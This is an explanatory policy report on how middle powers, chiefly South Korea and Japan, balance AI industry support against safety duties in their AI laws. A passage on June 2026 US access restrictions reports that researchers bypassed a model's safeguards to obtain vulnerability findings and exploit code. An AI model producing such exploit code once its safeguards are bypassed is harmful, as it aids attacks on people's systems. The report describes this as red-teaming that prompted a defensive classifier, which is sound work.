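# How middle powers balance AI competitiveness against safety in their AI laws

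## Why middle powers face a choice between AI competitiveness and safety

A middle power usually means a state that has economic, technical or diplomatic weight but is not a great power. In artificial intelligence, the great powers are the United States and China, so the middle powers are those that cannot match either country in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. They include South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. Their governments want a strong AI industry at home. They also want protection from the harm that advanced models could do, and most of those models come from foreign companies. Each government has had to decide whether it must give up some competitiveness for safety and, if so, how much.

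The term "middle power" has a longer history in diplomacy. In a policy brief, Higgott (2026) argues that the classic picture of middle powers as "good international citizens" was always overstated and is now outdated, and that today's middle powers hedge between the major powers issue by issue. Leicht, in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, uses the term for advanced economies that do not develop their own frontier systems, which is close to the sense that matters for AI law.

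These seven countries start from a similar dependence but have legislated very differently. South Korea has a binding AI law, while Singapore relies mostly on voluntary frameworks. A traditional list of middle powers might omit Singapore and the UAE because they are small, but both have put far more money and talent into AI than their size would suggest. France's legal position differs from the others' because it belongs to the European Union and takes most of its AI law from the EU AI Act. The French government therefore pursues its aims largely by negotiating in Brussels over a text that binds 27 countries.

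### Where the chips and models are

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Building one takes many specialised chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States. China is a distant second with about 10%, even counting the chips it makes itself, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects China's Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026.

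The two leading countries are closer in their counts of notable AI models, but the rest are still far behind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Canada, France and the United Kingdom had one each. These totals rise as Epoch AI adds models to the underlying database. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites later figures for 2025 from South Korea's science ministry, with 59 models from the United States, 35 from China and 8 from South Korea. A notable model need not be a frontier model, since Epoch AI also includes models that are historically significant or heavily cited. Brookings places the Korean models below the best American and Chinese ones.

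It is hard to see how middle powers could close the gap when American companies spend so much more. According to Brookings, five of those companies are expected to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. The European Commission's July 2026 tender for up to seven large AI computing sites offered up to 10 billion euros of public money. Middle powers do have some strengths in hardware. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, are among the three leading makers of the fast memory that AI chips need, though making one component is far from building a frontier model.

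### How a law picks out a frontier model

Legislators who want special duties for frontier models need a test that companies can apply before release. The usual test is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). When a developer does not publish this figure, Epoch AI can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the training run in seconds.

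Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at best and manages 40% of that in practice. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the training compute is:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law's duties apply. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and this imaginary model used nearly seven times that much. Under a law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the company would have no extra duties unless it ran the same training on about 29,000 chips or more.

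The figure is easier to state than to check. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest systems, so a regulator has to estimate the number or have the power to demand it. Size is also an imperfect guide to ability. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly available model, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) than xAI's Grok 4. Yet Stanford HAI reports that the two achieve comparable results on several benchmarks, and credits this to careful pruning and selection of the training data. A threshold set to cover the larger model could easily miss the smaller one.

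### Race framing and its critics

Race framing presents AI policy as a contest between countries in which delay or regulation means falling behind. It sets competitiveness (investment, home-grown companies, quick adoption) against safety. If there is a race, the time a developer spends on tests and paperwork gives rivals a chance to get ahead, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can launch somewhere else. The argument is stronger in a middle power than in the United States because a foreign developer loses less by staying out of a smaller market, and domestic developers have less money to spend on compliance.

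French presidential candidate Gabriel Attal said in June 2026 that the "AI war has already begun", The Edge Singapore reported. Brookings is more measured but also leans towards competitiveness, arguing that Europe has relied too heavily on regulation and built too little, and that long development times make further delay dangerous. It concedes that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, which supports the case for regulation.

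Critics dispute how the AI race is usually described. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, argues that zero-sum rhetoric between the United States and China has sidelined AI governance. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues that middle powers gain more from partnerships built on complementary strengths than from pursuing independence they cannot achieve. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that the race middle powers can win is to integrate frontier AI into their own economies and governments.

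Safety rules may help middle powers if their goal is to get AI widely adopted. Hospitals and grid operators are unlikely to give critical tasks to systems they don't trust, and credible rules could provide some of that trust. Brookings argues similarly that buyers of industrial AI in health care, power and railways may care more about safety, reliability and legal jurisdiction than about price, and that suppliers from middle powers could do well in these sectors. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht urges safety advocates in these countries to stop trying to steer frontier development abroad and to work on making deployment go well at home.

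These arguments are based on how buyers are likely to behave, not on measurements of whether a safety law has raised adoption anywhere. They also fit some rules better than others. A rule about AI in hospitals protects the hospital's own patients, so the hospital has a reason to want it. But a duty to check whether a frontier model can help with cyberattacks protects millions of people who are not the developer's customers and will never pay for the protection, so the conflict between competitiveness and safety is hardest to argue away for this kind of rule.

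### From strategies to bans

Governments can choose from policy tools that range from non-binding to binding. A national strategy sets targets and budgets but binds nobody outside the state. Soft law consists of guidelines, codes and standards that carry official weight but no legal penalty, though a company that ignores them risks its reputation and perhaps a public contract. Reporting duties are legally binding. They may require a developer to tell an authority when a model passes a compute threshold or a serious incident occurs. These duties are easy to meet and give officials information they would otherwise lack.

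Pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous capabilities before its public release, can be voluntary or compulsory. Several countries have an AI safety or security institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks but usually has no power to regulate. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days before wider release (Fortune, 2026).

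A fine must be large enough relative to the company to deter it. Investors valued Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, at $965 billion in May 2026, so a penalty of a few thousand dollars would work only as a public rebuke. Governments can also order a model to be suspended or banned. This requires an authority with legal power over the developer and, if the developer is foreign, a local office or market that the developer does not want to lose. The United States has both the developers and legal power over them, and it used that power in June 2026.

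### The access restrictions of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Foreign governments had reason to feel included at that point, because Anthropic had recently announced that it was extending Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*).

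On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using both models. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

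The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. This is a developer's account of its own product, though Anthropic also says the directive gave no details of the security concern that would let anyone check that account. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests than before, so the extra safety made the product less useful.

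The US government lifted the restrictions in stages, starting with American organisations. In late June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Users worldwide regained access the next day, while Anthropic was still discussing with officials when its other Mythos partners, including foreign ones, could regain access.

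The government treated OpenAI similarly but less harshly. On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, and The Next Web (2026) reported that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the limit as a government request that the company accepted, whereas Winter-Levy writes that the government barred a public release. OpenAI opposed making the arrangement a long-term default, partly because it keeps the best tools from "global partners who need them". The models became generally available on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

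### What access dependence does to the choice

The episode exposed access dependence, a country's reliance on foreign companies and governments to use frontier models. Greenberg Traurig, an American law firm, warned clients that controls of this kind can extend to internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests to a restricted model automatically. For example, a Toronto bank with such a model built into its software could lose part of its operations because of a dispute in Washington.

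British users lost access to Fable 5 even though the UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test the model's safeguards before the launch. Officials learned about the model through testing but gained no say over who could use it. Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blaming "over-reliance on certain models" and calling on countries to "build out and diversify".

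This dependence mostly gives a government drafting an AI law a reason to be lenient, because strict duties on American developers give them one more reason to launch late in that country or skip it. The obvious alternative is sovereign AI, a policy of securing national control over some of the models, chips, data or data centres a country relies on. But a government that is spending public money on national developers will hesitate to burden them too. However, a government that wants early access to new models and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks may need a law that entitles it to ask for them. Anthropic promised both to the US government in the settlement that ended the restrictions, but made no such promise to other governments.

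Sovereign AI can only partly reduce this dependence. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends it while accepting that reliance on American and Chinese technology is unavoidable. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing Japanese models for robotics, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and Brookings points out that this leaves it exposed to US jurisdiction. Brookings also suggests keeping open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a fallback if access to proprietary models fails. Foreign governments cannot switch off downloaded copies, but that same lack of central control prevents safety regulators from recalling them.

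## South Korea: a binding law with small fines and a delayed start

South Korea has more at stake in AI than most middle powers, because its companies make both AI models and the memory that AI chips need. It is the only one of the seven countries, apart from France, whose rules come from the EU, with a general AI law that carries fines. The AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, supports industry and places duties on AI companies, including a safety duty for developers of frontier models. The government has interpreted those duties so narrowly that few companies have to do much, and it has put off enforcing them for at least a year.

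### From nineteen bills to one Act

Members of the National Assembly elected in 2024 introduced 19 AI bills. Five came from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two jointly from both sides, according to a law firm's note, Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). The Assembly merged the bills into one Act, which it passed on 26 December 2024. That day, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) described the Act as having three parts: new national bodies for AI policy, support for the industry, and a "trust foundation" for the riskier kinds of AI.

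The purpose clause has the same mixture, aiming to protect human rights and dignity while "strengthening national competitiveness" (CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025) places the Act between a European model built on rights and an American one built on promoting industry, somewhat closer to the American. The Act has no counterpart to the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices, as the article headings published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) show.

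Most of the softening came after the Act passed. The Act left many details to an enforcement decree, a government regulation that the science ministry had a year to write. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put promotion ahead of regulation, citing international trends and the needs of a growing domestic industry. Officials consulted the ministries and agencies responsible for medicines, finance, nuclear safety and privacy, and agreed that a company that meets similar duties under another law, such as the one on digital medical products, has also met its duties under the AI Basic Act.

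The government also renamed the Act's central policy body from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, interprets the new name as a move from oversight to economic growth. Kim Kyeong-man, the ministry's deputy minister for AI policy, told reporters that the Act "passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going" (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*).

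### Labels for generated content

The Act imposes three sets of duties on AI companies, and the transparency duties apply to the most companies. Under Article 31, a company must tell users in advance if a service uses generative AI (which produces text, images, sound or video) or high-impact AI. High-impact AI is South Korea's legal category for AI in sensitive areas such as health, energy, hiring and credit. The company must also label generative AI output.

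The form of the label depends on where the output goes, according to a report by Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, on the ministry's briefing in January 2026. Inside a service, a logo or an on-screen notice is enough. A chatbot can show the notice before the conversation begins, and a game can mark which characters are AI. Once users can download or share the output, the company can either add a mark that people can see or hear, or embed a machine-readable one, such as metadata, and tell the user about it in words.

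Companies must give deepfakes a label that viewers will clearly recognise, taking the viewers' age into account, but an invisible watermark is enough for a generated cartoon. These duties apply to any company that provides the AI service to users in South Korea, including foreign companies. A person who makes a picture with the service and posts it online does not have to label it.

Companies have found even this track hard to apply. By September 2026 the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about transparency, the Electronic Times reported (조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*).

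### High-impact AI and the human in the loop

The second track protects people from AI that makes important decisions about them. The Act names ten areas, including energy supply, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring, lending, transport, decisions by public bodies, and the assessment of school pupils. The government can add others by decree. A system in one of these areas is high-impact only if it could also significantly affect someone's life, safety or basic rights.

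Article 33 makes the company check its own system before launch. If it is unsure, it can ask the ministry, which normally has 30 days to answer and can extend that once by another 30. Article 34 then requires the company to:

- write and run a risk management plan;
- prepare a way to explain the system's results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, its training data;
- set up measures to protect users;
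- put a named person in charge of supervising the system;
- keep records of all this for five years and publish the main points on its website, apart from trade secrets.

The draft decree treats a company that uses a system in its own service as having done these things if the system's developer has done them. Article 35 adds an impact assessment, in which the company works out whose basic rights the system could affect, how, and what would reduce the harm. The law firm Cooley describes this as a duty to "make efforts" to carry out the assessment, which is weaker than the other duties.

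The ministry has narrowed the high-impact category by excluding any system in which a human intervenes in the final decision, because it considers such a system controllable. According to Jie, officials said in January 2026 that, with this exclusion, no service in South Korea counted as high-impact, though self-driving cars with no human ready to take over might qualify later. Hiring and lending are on the statute's list, but a bank can stay outside the category by having an employee make the final decision on each loan.

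How much that employee has to do is unclear. At a November 2026 seminar covered by ZDNet Korea, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, argued that if staff consult an AI score before they decide, someone has to establish how far the score determined the result (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Kang said the criteria for this need to be clearer.

Kang also found that the word "provide" may leave a gap in the law. A bank that builds its own system to screen loan applicants provides them with loans but uses the AI only internally. It could argue that it is not an AI business and need not tell applicants that a machine assessed them, and applicants who don't know that can hardly challenge the result. Kang did not claim that the law exempts such a bank, only that the wording leaves room for the argument. 서울신문's *[단독] 생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026) reported that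 the ministry was already revising its guideline on high-impact AI in September.

### Safety duties above 10^26 FLOP

Article 32 sets a legal safety duty for frontier models, which Korean officials call high-performance AI. They described the duty as the first of its kind in the world, but the EU's duties for general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP began to apply in August 2025.

South Korea's compute threshold is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure. The ministry chose it with American practice in mind, since California's law on frontier AI uses the same number, and also because it expected the technology to advance. Some summaries, including Cooley's, mention only this threshold, but the rules in force have three criteria:

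- the developer used at least 10^26 FLOP in total to train the system;
- the system uses state-of-the-art technology;
- its risks could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

A system must meet all three criteria. Digital Today reported this from the ministry's briefing, and BSA, the software industry's trade association, confirms it in a comment to the ministry, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026). The second and third are matters of judgement, so the ministry could leave out a model that is clearly above the compute threshold.

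In January 2026 the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. Developers have since released much more capable models, but many disclose too little about training for outsiders to easily check whether this is still true. The first model to meet the criteria is more likely to come from a foreign developer than a Korean one.

A developer whose model meets the criteria must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life. It must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science minister. The developer examines its own model, and BSA's account of Article 32 includes no duty to let a public body test the model before release.

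South Korea does have a public body that could do such testing, the AI Safety Institute. The country set it up in November 2024, six months after hosting an international AI summit in Seoul, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. Article 12 of the Act gives the institute a legal basis. An Electronic Times reporter who visited in October 2026 found it building a national system for evaluating AI safety (정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*). Its experts also help staff the help desk for companies, according to MLex's *South Korea opens help desk as AI law takes effect* (2026).

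In the summer of 2026 the ministry circulated a draft notice with more detailed rules for Article 32. The draft would require a developer to make three reports after its model causes a serious incident. The developer would have to notify the ministry within a day of learning of the incident, describe its first response within seven days of that notification, and submit a final report within 15 days of it. The final report would cover the cause, the damage and a plan to prevent a repeat.

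BSA, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, objected that 15 days is too short to find the cause of a complicated failure. It also objected that the 24-hour deadline is shorter than the EU's, which is 15 days for most serious incidents. The EU rule covers high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, so it is an imperfect comparison for a frontier model. California also allows 15 days, but only 24 hours when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

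BSA's point about modified models is harder to answer. The draft counts fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to a task) towards total compute. A developer could train a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, and a second company could then fine-tune it with another 6 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26, which is above it. If the model also met the other two criteria, the second company could take on every duty in Article 32, including the duty to assess risks from the original training, which it never saw. The original developer would have none. BSA asked the ministry to limit the second company's duties to risks created by its own changes. The draft excludes computation that made no substantial contribution to the model's performance, but it does not define "substantial".

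### Orders, representatives and fines

The science ministry enforces the Act. Article 40 lets it investigate companies, and it can then order them to correct a breach or suspend a service that threatens safety. Cooley lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative when the law requires one, and disobeying an order or refusing an inspection. Jie says only companies that ignore a corrective order can be fined. The Electronic Times' December 2026 coverage supports Cooley on the duty to tell users.

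The ministry cannot directly fine a developer for breaking the safety rules for frontier models. If a developer never assessed its model's risks, the ministry would first have to discover this and order it to do so. The ministry could fine the developer only if it disobeyed that order, up to a maximum of 30 million won, or about $20,000.

A foreign company without an office in South Korea must appoint a representative there if it passes any of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily Korean users over three months. It may also need one if the ministry has fined it for disobeying an order, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Korean reporters expected the rule to affect OpenAI and Google, among others, as in The Asia Business Daily's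 *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. The representative answers the government's questions and handles safety reports, which gives officials a contact who is subject to Korean law.

For a company that barely passes the first revenue threshold, the maximum fine is 0.003% of a year's revenue. An order to suspend its service would hurt the company far more, but it would also hurt Korean businesses that had built the service into their products, so the ministry has a reason not to issue one.

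### What the grace period suspends

The government's grace period suspends both fines and fact-finding investigations. Cooley describes a year without fines, while others describe a year without fines or investigations, mainly because the ministry changed its plan. In its November 2025 text on the draft decree, the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year for fines and said it was still collecting opinions on how the period would work. On 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect, it announced that the period would also cover fact-finding investigations, according to the summary of the official statement in MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). Digital Today and the International Trade Administration report the same.

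The ministry can still investigate in extreme cases, such as those involving deaths, human rights violations or serious damage to the country. The duties have applied since 22 January 2026, so a company that doesn't label its deepfakes is breaking the law, but for now it faces no fine or routine inspection.

Suspending investigations probably matters more than suspending fines of this size. Inspections can show whether a company has a risk plan, and without them a government depends largely on what companies choose to tell it. The help desk is no substitute, because it keeps consultations confidential and lets companies ask anonymously. IAPP quotes ministry documents in which officials said they wanted an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

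### The industrial half of the statute

The AI Basic Act is at least as much an industrial policy as a safety law. Its chapter on developing the industry has 17 articles, on subjects including training data, start-ups, data centres, skilled workers and expansion abroad. The chapter on ethics and trust has ten, and only Articles 31 to 36 put duties on companies.

The government's plans also favour competitiveness. The official strategy for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, and introduces this goal alongside American and Chinese plans from July 2025. None of its twelve strategic areas, which include computing infrastructure, AI models, defence and regulatory reform, has safety in its title.

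Spending is even more lopsided. The science ministry's 2027 budget includes more than 6 trillion won (about $4 billion) for AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won (about $20 million) for safety and trust. The lawmaker Lee Ju-hee obtained the figures, and the Electronic Times put the ratio at 224 to 1 (박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). The ratio somewhat overstates the neglect, because data centres cost far more than evaluation staff in any country, but $20 million is still not much for a government that wants to supervise frontier models.

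Part of the larger sum supports sovereign AI. Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and science minister, wants to reach world-class AI soon by building on models and chips that the state has developed with companies. In November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee assigned a new task force to create a fully Korean set of AI technologies (김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The task force must test at least ten combinations of Korean AI models and chips, build three services on them and deploy those services at five or more public or industrial sites. Another task force will look for ways to obtain a trillion tokens (short pieces of text) of training data in areas such as Korean language and robotics.

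These targets are modest compared with the goal of joining the United States and China as leading AI powers. They could still make Korea less dependent on access to American AI, because a Korean model running on Korean chips would keep working if the US government cut off an American model. They also make the science ministry both the main sponsor of Korean developers and the regulator that would have to inspect them.

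### Too strict or too weak

Industry and civil society both criticized the draft decree when it appeared in November 2025. Companies said regulation would "hinder AI competitiveness", while civil society groups called it "virtually non-existent" (Lee, 2025, *S. Korea*).

ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, makes the fullest version of the industry case. It praises the measures on data, AI clusters and talent as a possible model for other countries, but argues that the Act's regulatory half could undermine them. 김 and 오마르 (2025), in *통합적 접근의 명암*, argue that the compute threshold, the labelling rules and the high-impact category produce paperwork without making companies more accountable for harm. They also think the rules favouring small firms could keep Korean companies from reaching the size they need to compete globally. The English edition, ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s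 AI Policy* (2025), recommends that the National Assembly narrow the definition of an AI system so that the Act covers only systems that raise new problems.

ITIF published its analysis in September 2025, before the ministry finished the decree, and the final rules removed much of the burden it feared. The ministry said in January 2026 that no model fell under the safety track and no domestic service fell under the high-impact track. Amazon Web Services, which must comply with the Act, has since praised the government for spending the first year on guidance rather than punishment, and called the Korean law a reference for other regulators (심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*).

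The industry's complaint about uncertainty has proved more justified. A company that builds its systems around provisional guidelines may have to rebuild them when the final ones come out. Rebuilding costs money even if nobody is fined, and start-ups without a legal department will find it hardest to keep up.

In response to civil society, the ministry says that the law has to win public trust without stopping development, and that the Assembly can build on it later. Kim described the law as the most basic level of global consensus. Bae made a different argument on social media in September 2026, writing that a leading country moderating its pace is very different from a country that is still catching up slowing itself down (박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*). He also called for brakes that work properly.

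On the evidence of the first year, the civil society groups have the stronger case. When the Act took effect, officials could not name anyone covered by two of its three tracks, and they had suspended routine enforcement of the third. The law also does little for people whom AI has already harmed. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, told the November seminar that the Act does not deal adequately with compensation, or with how developers and operators should share the blame when an AI agent causes an accident. But Jeong asked lawmakers to assess the economic and social effects before adding new rules.

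### Amendments and the January 2027 deadline

The Assembly has amended the Act more than once, mostly to help the industry. It passed the first amendment, which combined nine bills, on 30 December 2025, before the Act took effect, according to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025). Some of the changes, including the committee's new name, applied from 22 January 2026, and the rest from 21 July. Public bodies must now consider certain AI products first when they buy, and AI start-ups can get money from a state-backed venture fund, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026).

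The July changes also help people who struggle to use or afford AI. The draft rules extended this group to jobseekers, farmers, women returning to work after a career break and employees of small firms outside the Seoul region, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). Another amendment, passed in October 2026, requires training data built with public money to go into AI Hub, a shared national collection (이, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*, 2026).

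The regulatory half is still under review. In March 2026 the ministry set up a study group of academics, companies and civil society organisations to propose improvements. BSA, which belongs to the group, expects it to consider whether training compute is still a suitable test and whether Article 32 should apply to models or to the systems built on them. BSA asked the ministry to delay the incident-reporting rules until the group had finished.

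In November the National AI Strategy Committee adopted principles for future AI laws. Members of the current Assembly had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's full four years. The committee wants ministries to amend the AI Basic Act and other laws before they write new ones, and to clarify companies' duties rather than add to them. The principles allow for fast legislation if AI misuse becomes a real danger to life, physical safety or basic rights and existing laws cannot deal with it. The committee also gave a task force on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until June 2027 to find ten additions to the national action plan.

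The grace period is due to end in January 2027. On 8 December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, the main employers' association, said it had asked the government to extend the period (김 (2026), in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*). The federation argued that the transparency standards were still vague and that the ministry had not yet finalised its notice on the duties for high-impact AI.

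Small companies have made the same request. In a survey of 101 start-ups presented at the National Assembly in January 2026, only 2% had drawn up a compliance plan and were working on it. The survey is nearly a year old, so it doesn't show how many are ready now. The ministry had said from the start that it might extend the period if international standards or market conditions changed, but by 8 December the government had not announced a decision.

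## Japan: a promotion law without penalties

In May 2025, five months after South Korea passed its general AI law, Japan passed a much softer one, the AI Promotion Act. It asks companies to cooperate with the government and sets no penalty for those that refuse. Officials chose this approach because they thought Japan was using AI too little and investing too little in it. Eighteen months later, the government had decided that requests were not enough for the most capable models and was drafting penalties.

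### How the rules for large models fell away

In early 2024 Japan seemed likely to regulate frontier developers. That February a working group in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party published an outline for a law on "responsible AI". Under the outline, the government would have designated the largest foundation models, which are general models that other companies build products on. Developers of the designated models would have had to test them and report to the government, or face penalties.

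Two months later, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (自由民主党, 2024) had separate chapters on competitiveness and safety, with the goal of making Japan the world's most "AI-friendly" country. In May, the government's AI Strategy Team was still considering when binding law should apply and how to treat developers of high-impact, high-risk AI (*「AI制度に関する考え方」について*, 2024).

An expert group then met seven times from July 2024 and recommended a lighter law. According to Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024), the group wanted legal rules only where the government could not expect companies to act voluntarily, because too much regulation could hold back innovation. It also wanted a legal basis for asking companies, including foreign ones, for information after a serious problem. For AI in essential services, the summary of its interim report shows that the group preferred to rely on each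 industry's existing laws.

Officials justified the Act mainly by pointing to Japan's weak position in AI. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025) gives two reasons for the law: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many of its people were anxious about it. FPF's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by a data protection think tank, adds that the Cabinet Office cited a Stanford University ranking that put Japan 12th in the world for private AI investment. The Act has no special category for large models or risky uses.

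### What the Act asks of companies

The Act passed on 28 May 2025 and took full effect on 1 September. It is a fundamental law, a type of Japanese statute that sets principles and national policy and leaves the detail to later plans and laws. It defines AI broadly, as technology that replicates human abilities such as reasoning and judgement, and the systems that use it.

The prime minister chairs the Act's main institution, the AI Strategic Headquarters, and every other cabinet minister is a member. The headquarters draws up the AI Basic Plan, the national strategy the Act requires. The government must also write guidelines in line with international norms, support research, and help provide computing power, data and training.

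Article 7 covers companies that develop AI, offer it or use it in their business. It encourages them to actively use AI and tells them to cooperate with government policy. FPF describes this as a non-binding duty to make reasonable efforts, while the Cabinet Office summary uses the stronger phrase "must cooperate". The difference has little practical effect because the Act sets no penalties.

Article 16 gives the state its power to investigate. Officials can collect information on AI trends and analyse cases in which someone violated people's rights by using AI for an improper purpose or in an inappropriate way. They can then give companies guidance, advice and information, and take "other necessary measures". The article does not let them compel a company to answer, and it is poorly suited to dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. If a developer finds in testing that its model can write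 working cyberattacks, officials have no victim's case to analyse. They can ask for the test results, but the developer can decline.

### What the state can do when a company refuses

If a company ignores guidance, the government's next step is probably to name it publicly. Japanese news outlets have reported that officials would be able to do this in serious cases, but the Act does not explicitly give them that power. FPF thinks public naming could be a powerful deterrent in Japan, where companies value their reputation highly.

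Other laws do carry penalties. Police can investigate people who use AI to commit crimes, and industry regulators can act against companies in their sectors that use AI unlawfully. In 2026, parliament changed the data protection rules to help AI developers. The change will let companies share personal data without consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development or other work that counts as compiling statistics, with penalties for those that break the conditions. In July, the government was still preparing the detailed rules needed to apply it.

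These laws mostly apply to the people and companies using AI. A member of the government working group that began reviewing the Act in October 2026 pointed out that industry laws do not cover the stage when a developer builds and experiments with a model, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (*AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討*, 2026). No industry regulator therefore oversees the part of a frontier developer's work that matters most for safety.

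On copyright, the government has also only made requests. In August 2026 it issued principles urging AI companies to disclose their training data. The principles apply to overseas companies that offer AI in Japan, according to The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026). Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* noted that the draft was not legally binding.

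### The request to X over Grok

The Act's first prominent test came in January 2026, when users of the social media platform X were using its AI tool, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. On 16 January the Japanese government said the Cabinet Office had asked X to stop this and report how it planned to do so. Officials said they might issue guidance under the Act if nothing improved, according to a Kyodo News report carried in Bernama's *Japan Calls on X to Take Measures Against AI-Generated Sexualised Images* (2026).

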